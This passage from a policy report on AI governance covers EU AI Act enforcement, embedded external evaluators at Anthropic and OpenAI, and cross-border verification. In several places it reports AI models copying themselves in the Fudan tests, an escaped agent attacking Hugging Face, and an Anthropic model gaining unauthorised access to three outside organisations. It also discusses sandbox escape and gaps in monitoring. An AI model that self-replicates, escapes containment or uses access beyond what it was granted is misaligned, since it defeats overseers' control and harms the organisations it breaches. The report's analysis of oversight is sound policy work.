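- The medical and safety exception does not cover general monitoring of stress or burnout.

The first leaves a large gap, because an employer can learn much the same thing from the emails. Without the last one there would be another gap, because almost any employer could claim to be looking after its workers' health.

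The guidelines do not bind the courts. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, adds that each case needs its own assessment. A company that disagrees with the Commission can therefore go to court, and the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

Outside work and education, the Act mostly requires openness about emotion recognition. A shop may analyse its customers' faces to choose which advertisement to show them if it posts a clear notice, according to Gao (2026), in Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. It may not use emotion-recognition software on its cashiers. The ban protects people who would find it hard to refuse, such as employees, who cannot easily leave.

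### Standards for general-purpose models

According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every developer of a general-purpose model must document the model, share certain information with authorities and with companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used in training.

Developers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, reduce any "systemic" risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. Systemic risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation.

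The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer can argue that its model lacks dangerous capabilities, and the Commission can add a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It could therefore add a model such as Qwen2.5-72B, which copied itself in the Fudan tests but falls just below the threshold. Compute only helps to decide which models get a closer look, as the experts in the Oxford survey preferred.

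A code of practice explains how to comply, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies can sign the code or comply in another way. The safety and security chapter calls for developers to decide in advance how much risk they would accept and to hold back any model that exceeds that limit. Because developers propose their own limits, the code has the same weakness as California's law, but the Commission can challenge a limit it finds too high.

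### Standards that the EU postponed

The Act's most detailed minimum standards apply to high-risk systems. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Developers must manage risks, check their training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days beforehand.

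The postponement came in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI. It changed the timetable as follows:

| Rule | Type | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | Red line | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | Baseline | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Baseline | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
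| High-risk uses, such as hiring | Baseline | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Baseline | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Intimate images and child abuse material | Red line | None | 2 December 2026 |

The omnibus kept every ban and added two, but it delayed several minimum standards and weakened one. Companies now only have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas before they had to ensure that it was sufficient.

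The delay suggests that detailed product standards take longer to apply than bans, but not that all baselines do. The regulation attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards, national authorities and the bodies that assess products. A developer of hiring software needs to know how to measure accuracy, who will check it and what paperwork to submit, while a company that has to stop scraping faces from the internet does not. The duties on general-purpose models are also a baseline, but they depend on a code of practice instead of formal technical standards, and they started on time.

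The law also exempts older high-risk systems. A company that puts hiring software on the market before December 2027 can keep selling that model without meeting the new rules, unless it significantly changes the design. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The bans have no such exemption, so they also cover practices that were common before 2025.

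### The ban on AI-made intimate images

The omnibus began as a simplification bill that the Commission proposed in late 2025. Around the turn of the year, users of Elon Musk's social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Most of the victims were women, and some were children. The regulation refers only to the "widespread use" of systems that make such images and to an "urgent need" for an explicit prohibition, without mentioning Grok or any other incident.

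Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who helped lead the negotiations, called the ban "a key part of the Parliament's mandate" (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*). Negotiators agreed on the bill on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, 2026). The ban has applied since 2 December, less than a year after the Grok scandal.

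That is far quicker than the talks on autonomous weapons, but the two cases are very different. Few politicians want to defend software that makes fake nude images of strangers, and a bill that business wanted was already going through Parliament. The vote covered the whole package, so it does not show how many members would have supported the ban alone.

The ban forbids a company to sell or supply a system in either of two cases:

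1. The system's purpose is to make the forbidden material.
2. The material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

An app marketed as able to undress anyone falls under the first case. The developer of a general image generator, which falls under the second, can stay within the law by filtering requests, training the model to refuse and responding to reports of abuse. For most large AI companies, the red line is therefore a baseline in practice. Whether an intimate image of an adult is illegal depends on consent, and whether a company may sell the generator depends on its safeguards. *Chapter II*, a guide on an independent AI Act website, thus goes too far in saying that no assessment or consent can make a banned practice lawful (*Chapter II*).

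The regulation also says that the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to make images, so the ban is not a capability red line. Such a red line would be hard to write because a model that can draw a realistic person in any pose can probably draw that person naked. Banning the capability would therefore remove most image generators from the market. Developers and evaluators may still try to make a system produce child abuse material to check its safeguards, where national law gives them that right.

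Organisations and professionals break the ban if they use a system to make the material. But the Act does not apply to purely personal use, so a teenager who uses one at home to make a fake nude from a classmate's photograph does not violate it, although criminal law may well apply.

NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, a day after the ban took effect, that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification sites. One day is too short to judge the law. The regulator's task here is to find the operators and make them stop, since the sites' purpose is obvious enough that definition and measurement aren't a problem. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reported that the Commission's guidance was still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

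### What a breach could cost

For a banned practice, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, sets out. For a breach of the duties on general-purpose models, it is €15 million or 3 per cent, again whichever is higher. The omnibus changed neither limit. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the calculation is:

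| Breach | Percentage | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | 7% × €50 billion | €3.5 billion |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 3% × €50 billion | €1.5 billion |

California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far below the EU's maximums, though a first EU fine could be much lower than the law allows.

For small companies, the maximum fine for a banned practice is the lower of the two amounts. An undressing app with a turnover of €2 million would face at most 7 per cent of that, or €140,000. The Act's heaviest penalties therefore apply to large companies, which have most reason to comply anyway, and do much less to deter small operators that specialise in a banned practice. Each country also decides how far to fine public authorities, so a police force that misused facial recognition might pay nothing.

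The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, which could hurt a company more than a fine. If a fifth of the €50 billion came from products sold in the EU that depended on one model, a year without it would put €10 billion of sales at risk.

### Who enforces the Act

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. It also enforces the bans when an AI system's provider made the underlying model or when the system is built into a very large online platform. National authorities handle most other systems, and a separate EU body supervises the EU's own institutions.

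By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would serve as their single point of contact, Gao reported, citing a briefing by the European Parliament's think tank. When enforcement began in August, the Commission was still reminding countries to appoint authorities and give them enough money.

The AI Office is small for its task. Before its new powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The omnibus provides for adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it doesn't guarantee funding.

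The office has wide powers. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Rules on how the office evaluates models and handles cases that may end in a fine took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. People who work with AI developers can report violations to the office confidentially.

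### The first investigations

Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. All the recipients were developers of general-purpose models, and those with the most advanced models had to answer extra questions about systemic risk.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers matter most because of the Hugging Face attack and a second incident that summer, in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, Gao reported. On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for these companies to get their models under control and pointed out that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen,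 2026, in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office was asking developers about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. One question was whether they run models in environments the models cannot break out of. On 9 October, the Act's panel of independent scientists held a special meeting on loss of control and recursive self-improvement, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

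The investigation may fail because the Act might not cover a model that escapes during testing, a question Euronews raised in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the tests.

The Commission can reasonably reply that the Act requires developers of the most advanced models to reduce systemic risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. That requirement would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that has reached another company's servers is arguably operating in those conditions. This reply is stronger for a model already on sale than for one the company has never released.

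The Commission could open its first formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). It cannot fine a developer for breaching the general-purpose duties until it opens a case, so it had fined nobody under them by early December 2026. There is no sign of a fine for a banned practice either, though national authorities could have issued one with less publicity.

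### Four months of enforcement

The absence of fines is weak evidence about whether the bans work, since companies may have obeyed or nobody may have checked. There would be no case if a firm dropped an emotion-recognition product in 2025 because of the Act, or if it kept selling the product to employers who never complained. For the first 18 months, companies also knew that most of the authorities responsible for enforcing the bans had not started work.

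The minimum standards have produced the first visible investigations, probably in part because the AI Office can ask every developer of a general-purpose model for its documents without suspecting it of anything. To enforce a ban, an authority usually needs a complaint or some other reason to look at a particular company. The summer's hacks also fell outside all ten bans, so if the EU had adopted only the bans, it could not have used the Act to question OpenAI about the hacks.

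But the same investigations could expose a weakness in the standards. If the lawyers are right about the research exemption, the EU's duties begin too late to cover the accidents that most worry people who fear a loss of control. The EU would then need to extend the duties to the laboratory or ban releasing or testing models in ways that let them reach other people's computers. The Commission's first decision, and the court case that would probably follow, will be much better evidence than anything from the Act's first four months.

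## Checking compliance across borders, and who falls outside the rules

The European Commission can demand documents from any company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU. It has no such power over a foreign laboratory that sells nothing in Europe, or over another government's AI projects. States that agreed on a red line or a baseline would need another way to check whether the others were complying. They would also have to decide whether the rules covered armies, small companies and models that anyone can download.

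### What an inspector would have to see

A ban on a use is the hardest to inspect, because the evidence is in what people do. The same face-recognition model can unlock a phone or track a dissident, so an inspector would learn very little about mass surveillance from examining the model and would have to watch how police and intelligence services work. An inspector confirming that no AI can order a nuclear launch would need to study command systems, which every nuclear power keeps secret.

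To enforce a ban on a capability, an inspector has to test models, including those a developer uses only internally. These tests are sometimes wrong. When states inspect each other, an inspector can also test only the models they know about, so a government could submit harmless models and hide one that breaks the ban.

A testing standard is easier to check. The inspector can read the test records, interview the testers, repeat some of the tests and check that the company released the same model it tested. The last check could use a hash, a short code calculated from the model's weights. Changing even one weight changes the code, so two models with the same hash are almost certainly identical. But developers update their models often, and states would have to decide which updates need a new test. If the standard also covered internal models, the inspector would again have to worry about the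 eleventh model.

### Developers' own reports

The easiest way to learn about a model is to ask its developer, but an accurate report can still mislead. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in the private version.

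The difference matters because Anthropic had used a doubling of the pace of progress as a threshold for stricter safeguards. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. A foreign government that read only the public version would have had little reason to suspect this. Anthropic gave its reviewers the private version voluntarily, which a developer with something to hide would not do.

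### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators station inside banks.

Evaluators want this access because many used to see a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It also points out that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. Testing the finished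 model would not reveal a gap in that monitoring.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give METR this kind of access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years (Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026)).

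OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of the agreements differ considerably. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of them, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes more of Apollo's terms.

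| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What they may see | Internal tools, with access similar to an employee's | Selected public and unreleased models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with the text of their reasoning; selected safety tests and documents |
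| What they may publish | The results of their risk assessments | Two reports, including the questions they could not assess | One report, covering released models only |
| What the company may redact | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

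OpenAI's programme offers less than the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised in September. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to staff, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell the company before any substantive conversation. That rule would probably deter an employee who wanted to report a problem quietly. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet.

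### What the public gets to read

In its first large report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

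That right makes the report much more useful, because readers at least know which conclusions they have to take on trust. In June, by contrast, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before it was published.

Apollo has a similar right, but it also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

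### Why this is not yet verification between states

These evaluators cannot show one government that another is keeping an agreement. The companies chose them and negotiated the terms, and no treaty obliges the companies to continue. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. Gyges also considers METR too close to the industry, because some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. METR's willingness to question Anthropic's threshold is some evidence that it is not too close, but it doesn't give METR any authority that Anthropic cannot revoke.

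*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. If Anthropic can turn away experienced testers from an allied country, an inspector from a rival state would be unlikely to get access without a legal right of entry.

Foreign governments would not receive the full findings either, because Transluce will give its unredacted report only to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and everyone else will read the redacted version. The agreement also prevents Transluce from publishing results about internal models, the most important ones for a treaty on self-improving AI to cover.

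Deciding what to redact is harder between rival countries than between a company and the public. The evidence that would best convince China that an American laboratory had kept to a limit on AI self-improvement may also help a Chinese laboratory catch up. Attackers can also steal what inspectors learn. The AI evaluator METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole an access key for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

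Nuclear scientists working on a similar problem designed equipment that measures a warhead behind a barrier and shows only whether it matches an agreed description, so the inspector learns nothing about the design. An inspector checking an AI model might likewise run an agreed test inside the laboratory and leave with only a pass or fail result. Both governments would have to trust the test and the computer that ran it, and they would still need to know that the laboratory had declared all its models.

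### Monitoring large computing sites

Inspectors could look for undeclared models by watching the places where companies train them. Take a model that needs 10^26 operations, the threshold in California and New York. Suppose each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 manages in training, and the run takes 100 days of 86,400 seconds each:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 100 × 86,400) ≈ 29,000 chips

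At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site would draw about 40 megawatts, enough to power more than 30,000 American homes. Newer chips would reduce the number, but a site of this size is still hard to hide from satellites, electricity companies and chip suppliers.

Large sites are also concentrated in a few countries. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent (reported in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Inspections in these two countries would therefore reach about 90 per cent of that computing power, but both governments would have to consent, and one of them rejects binding international rules.

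An observer who sees that a data centre is busy cannot tell whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on. Developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would check that the recorded training could have produced the snapshots. This might work for new training runs if states could also trace where the chips went.

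Monitoring computing sites is a much better way to enforce limits on training than limits on use, because it would do little about a finished model. Qwen2.5-72B, the model that copied itself in the Fudan tests, has 72 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 144 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. Someone could carry the model across a border and run it on a few chips in an ordinary office.

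### Exchanging incident reports

The Soviet Union did not publicly admit the 1986 Chernobyl accident until two days after the explosion, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Within months, states adopted a convention that requires governments to notify other countries that a nuclear accident could affect. A similar duty to report AI accidents would need no foreign inspectors and would leave every decision about the technology with national governments.

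AI has no equivalent of the Swedish radiation detector, because stolen weights emit no radiation. An escaped agent may go unnoticed unless its victim realises what happened and reports it, as Hugging Face did. A government could also fear that reporting an escape would reveal how capable its companies' models are.

Aviation deals with part of this by separating investigation from punishment. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the inquiry, the countries that designed and built it can take part, and the aim is to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. AI companies would probably report more under such a rule. But while investigators can examine an aircraft's wreckage, the records of an AI incident usually belong to the company under investigation, which may have deleted them. The exchange would therefore need a minimum standard for keeping activity records.

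### Comparisons with chemical weapons, nuclear material and aircraft

Campaigners cite the Chemical Weapons Convention's success with declared stockpiles, but that success doesn't cover weapons that members fail to declare. Syria declared its stockpile in 2013, and the convention's investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin and chlorine in 2017. The convention also lets any member request a short-notice inspection of almost any site in another member's territory. No member used this power in the first 25 years, perhaps because a government that accused a rival and found nothing would look foolish.

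Inspectors would find it harder to verify the destruction of a forbidden AI model than of a chemical weapon. They can burn a tonne of nerve gas and know that it is gone, but a developer who deletes a model in front of them may have a copy elsewhere.

Nuclear safeguards rely on counting. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) weigh nuclear material, seal containers and film storerooms. A theft of 8 kilograms of plutonium, which the agency treats as roughly enough for a bomb, would leave the store short by that amount. Copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged, so a count would not reveal it. Counting works better for chips, because a stolen chip would be missing from the inventory.

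Nuclear inspections have also missed undeclared sites. Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared facilities, and the agency learned the full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. States then agreed on stronger inspection powers, but each country has to accept them separately. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also does not require inspections of weapons programmes in the five countries that had tested a bomb by 1967. An AI treaty on that model might exempt the United States and China, whose laboratories it most needs to cover.

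Aviation is the closest comparison for baselines. Under a 1944 convention, countries accept one another's airworthiness certificates if these meet common minimum standards, and a UN agency audits the national regulators. AI could follow the same pattern, since governments already test some models at home. According to Tanner and colleagues, an American government centre has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* notes that China requires developers to show that their models will not produce prohibited content on sensitive topics. This requirement serves a very different purpose, but it means that Chinese regulators are used to examining a model before release.

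Relying on another country's regulator can go badly wrong. Boeing's own staff did much of the US certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. China grounded the plane within a day of the second crash, in March 2019, and many other countries did so before the United States. They could enforce these bans because an airliner has to land in a country to serve it. A government that distrusts a foreign certificate for an AI model can ban the product from its shops and hospitals, but it can hardly stop people from downloading a copy or the model from attacking the country's computers from abroad.

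### Armies and security services

Verification cannot help where the rules do not apply. The EU's AI Act exempts systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The Council of Europe's convention excludes national defence entirely and lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security, provided those activities respect international law, including human rights law.

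These exclusions cover much of what campaigners want to prohibit. Autonomous weapons and nuclear launch decisions fall outside both texts, and much government surveillance may too. Police in an EU country break the law if they scan every face in a square to find a shoplifter. The ban does not apply to an intelligence agency that scans the same faces to find a spy, although other human rights law does. An army's system comes under the Act only if someone later uses it for another purpose, such as policing.

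Negotiators had legal reasons for the gap. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, and the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes national defence from its scope. States are discussing autonomous weapons in other forums, but those talks do not cover surveillance or self-improving AI.

The gap would be especially damaging for a capability ban. A use such as tracking shoppers has little to do with defence, but a model that can find software flaws or improve itself is valuable to both companies and armies. A government that wanted to keep such a model could move the project to its defence ministry, where foreign inspectors would have no right to see it.

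### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Where no law applies, a supplier's contract can be the only firm limit on how an army uses a model. According to GPD's *The AI Governance Void* (2026), the American government reportedly demanded that Anthropic permit "every lawful purpose in defence". Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and a week after the Delhi summit the government announced that it had cut ties with the company.

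GPD (Global Partners Digital) points out that the United States has no comprehensive federal law on the use of AI, so requiring only that uses be "lawful" excluded much less than Anthropic's terms did. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. In a memorandum of 5 June, Donald Trump ordered it to do so within 90 days. Tanner and colleagues report that in the same memorandum he told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

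The government has a reasonable argument. Voters can remove a president who misuses AI, but they did not choose Amodei, and an army cannot easily plan around a supplier that might object to an operation. The same argument is a reason for Congress to write the limits itself. Until it does, removing a company's restriction can leave the decision with the officials the restriction was meant to constrain.

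GPD frames the dispute as whether companies can take a principled position on what today's technology can do safely and reliably. This framing is persuasive for autonomous weapons, because a developer probably knows more than its customer about how often its model makes mistakes. It is less persuasive for surveillance, because the objection there is moral and a more reliable model could make the harm worse.

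Compliance with a contract's restrictions also has to be checked. A company that supplies a model over the internet can look for signs of misuse, but it may see very little of what happens on a classified military network. Even if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, Anthropic might have had to trust the Pentagon to keep them.

### Openly released models

Most baselines assume that a developer keeps control of its model. Someone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards without asking the developer, so a test of the model as released may be a poor guide to how people will use it. A sensible baseline would therefore require testing a version with its safeguards removed. If the model failed, the developer could still offer it through its own servers, where it can monitor users and withdraw access.

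The EU exempts developers of open general-purpose models from some of the documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. This is a fair compromise for ordinary models, because anyone can examine an open model directly and has less need of the paperwork. The bans apply to both open and closed systems.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies an open model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who removes them and publishes the result will usually escape the duties on general-purpose models, even though the new version may be far more dangerous. A red line on supplying such models would cover such cases in principle, but the publisher might be anonymous and live in a country that had not signed.

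### Light duties for many or heavy duties for few

Suppose a country has five frontier developers and 2,000 smaller ones. These invented figures show what different rules might cost each year:

| Rule | Cost per company | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Light duties for everyone | $5,000 | About $10 million |
| Heavy duties for the frontier five | $2 million | $10 million |
| Heavy duties for everyone | $2 million | About $4 billion |

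The first two cost the same, so the choice between them depends on where the danger is. Someone who mainly fears a self-improving model would spend the $10 million on the frontier five. Someone worried about chatbots that harm children would spread it more widely, because a small company can build such a chatbot cheaply on another developer's model. Heavy duties for everyone would drive many small companies out of business and leave the market to the largest ones.

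Bans are easier to apply to a wide range of companies than testing requirements are. A prohibition on making sexual images of children imposes no paperwork on a company that sells translation software. A requirement to report serious incidents also adds little work for a company that has none. Safety cases and independent evaluations are far more burdensome, so it makes sense to reserve them for models that could cause a catastrophe.

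It is difficult to identify those models without missing any. California's heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue indicates a company's ability to pay for compliance, but it is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing could train a frontier model and owe only the lighter duties.

A single compute threshold can also miss specialised models that are dangerous at a much smaller size. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump later revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for most models but 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological data, a thousand times lower. Separate thresholds cover a small laboratory whose model might help design a virus, without burdening start-ups that make low-risk software. But governments have to choose a threshold for each danger and keep revising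 it as training becomes more efficient.

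## What governments have been willing to agree to

By early December 2026, governments had not agreed on any global red line with a means of enforcement or any binding global baseline. They had signed several voluntary statements, which give some idea of the kinds of rules they will accept and in what order.

### Two Security Council debates

The UN Security Council debated AI in September 2025 and again on 23 September 2026. Segerie, an organiser of the Global Call, described the first debate on LessWrong. ABC News and BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) covered the second.

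| Year | Speaker | Main request | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Guterres | A treaty banning autonomous weapons by 2026; AI must never make prohibited weapons easier to get | Bans |
| 2025 | Bengio | International red lines | Bans |
| 2025 | China | Human control of AI; no weapons that operate without people | Ban |
| 2025 | France | No life-or-death decisions by autonomous weapons | Ban |
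| 2025 | United States | No centralised global governance | Neither |
| 2026 | Amodei | No use of AI to build biological weapons; common tests and verification | Both |
| 2026 | Altman | Strong evidence of safety before a company builds a system; cooperation between rival states | Standard |
| 2026 | Delangue | Monitoring and disclosure of incidents | Standard |
| 2026 | Bengio | Recognition of a threat that no state can contain alone | Not specified |
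| 2026 | United Kingdom | A single set of global safety standards | Standard |
| 2026 | France | International regulation, as with atomic energy | Not specified |
| 2026 | China | Free choice of technology, open models and no rival blocs | Neither |
| 2026 | United States | No new global governance structure | Neither |

Most of the 2025 speakers in the table wanted bans, while the most common request in 2026 was for standards. The real change was probably smaller, because Segerie chose quotations that showed support for red lines, whereas reporters in 2026 concentrated on the company executives.

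Segerie concluded that almost all the countries favoured some red lines, but the bans he quoted from China and France concern autonomous weapons. A government can oppose those weapons without having a view on whether a company may release a model that copies itself.

Segerie was unenthusiastic about Guterres's second request in 2025, telling a critic that the campaign had not been advocating it. He also agreed that some red lines are "pretty useless". For example, a ban on anything that makes chemical weapons slightly easier to build would cover good chemistry tutors, whom nobody wants to ban.

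Altman did not give the Council a list of forbidden systems. He asked for evidence before a company builds anything, which is a demanding standard because a company without the evidence would have to stop. He also reminded the Council that rival countries had sometimes cooperated over a powerful new technology.

Bengio presented the Global Call to the Council in 2025. In 2026 he called the dangers "real and imminent", but he proposed no specific rule in the reported remarks. This may be because he now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, which is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it.

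The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, had the clearest diplomatic plan. He said the UK would put control of AI at the centre of the G20's discussions during its 2027 presidency and seek a single set of global standards. The G20 is much smaller than the UN and includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either could block an agreement.

### A narrow ban on biological weapons

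Biological weapons may be the most promising subject for a new ban. In 2025 Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would pioneer an AI verification system to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, and that he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. A year later Amodei asked the Council for an agreement on biological weapons and for common standards for testing and for handling misuse and loss of control.

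Few governments would have to give up anything they openly want. But the convention has no inspectors, so states would have to build a verification system from scratch. On the day Amodei spoke, the American representative rejected new global structures. States could quickly sign a ban that lacks verification, but it would be as easy to break as the convention.

### What China wants

Chinese leaders regularly say that people must stay in control of AI. Xi Jinping urged this at the White House in September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). He urged it again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

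China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, was more concerned with access. He told the Security Council that every country should be free to choose its AI technology, and warned against "digital hegemony" and cliques that force others to take sides. He wanted countries to promote open-source models, the approach Chinese developers have taken.

These positions are compatible but would be awkward to combine in a treaty. Almost any government can endorse "human control" because the principle does not specify which systems are out of control. Support for open models is more concrete, and it conflicts with any baseline that requires a developer to monitor or withdraw its model after release.

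China also has reason to distrust standards written mainly by America's allies, because the United States restricts its access to advanced chips. In 2025 China proposed its own global AI organisation, with an emphasis on sharing the technology. China is unlikely to accept a halt. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said that China remembers missing an earlier industrial revolution and the humiliation that followed, and has "absolutely no intention" of missing this one (Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*).

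### The declaration of 21 September

Two days before the second Council debate, the leaders of Norway and Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The text, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, contains three demands, each addressed to a different group:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory tests before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
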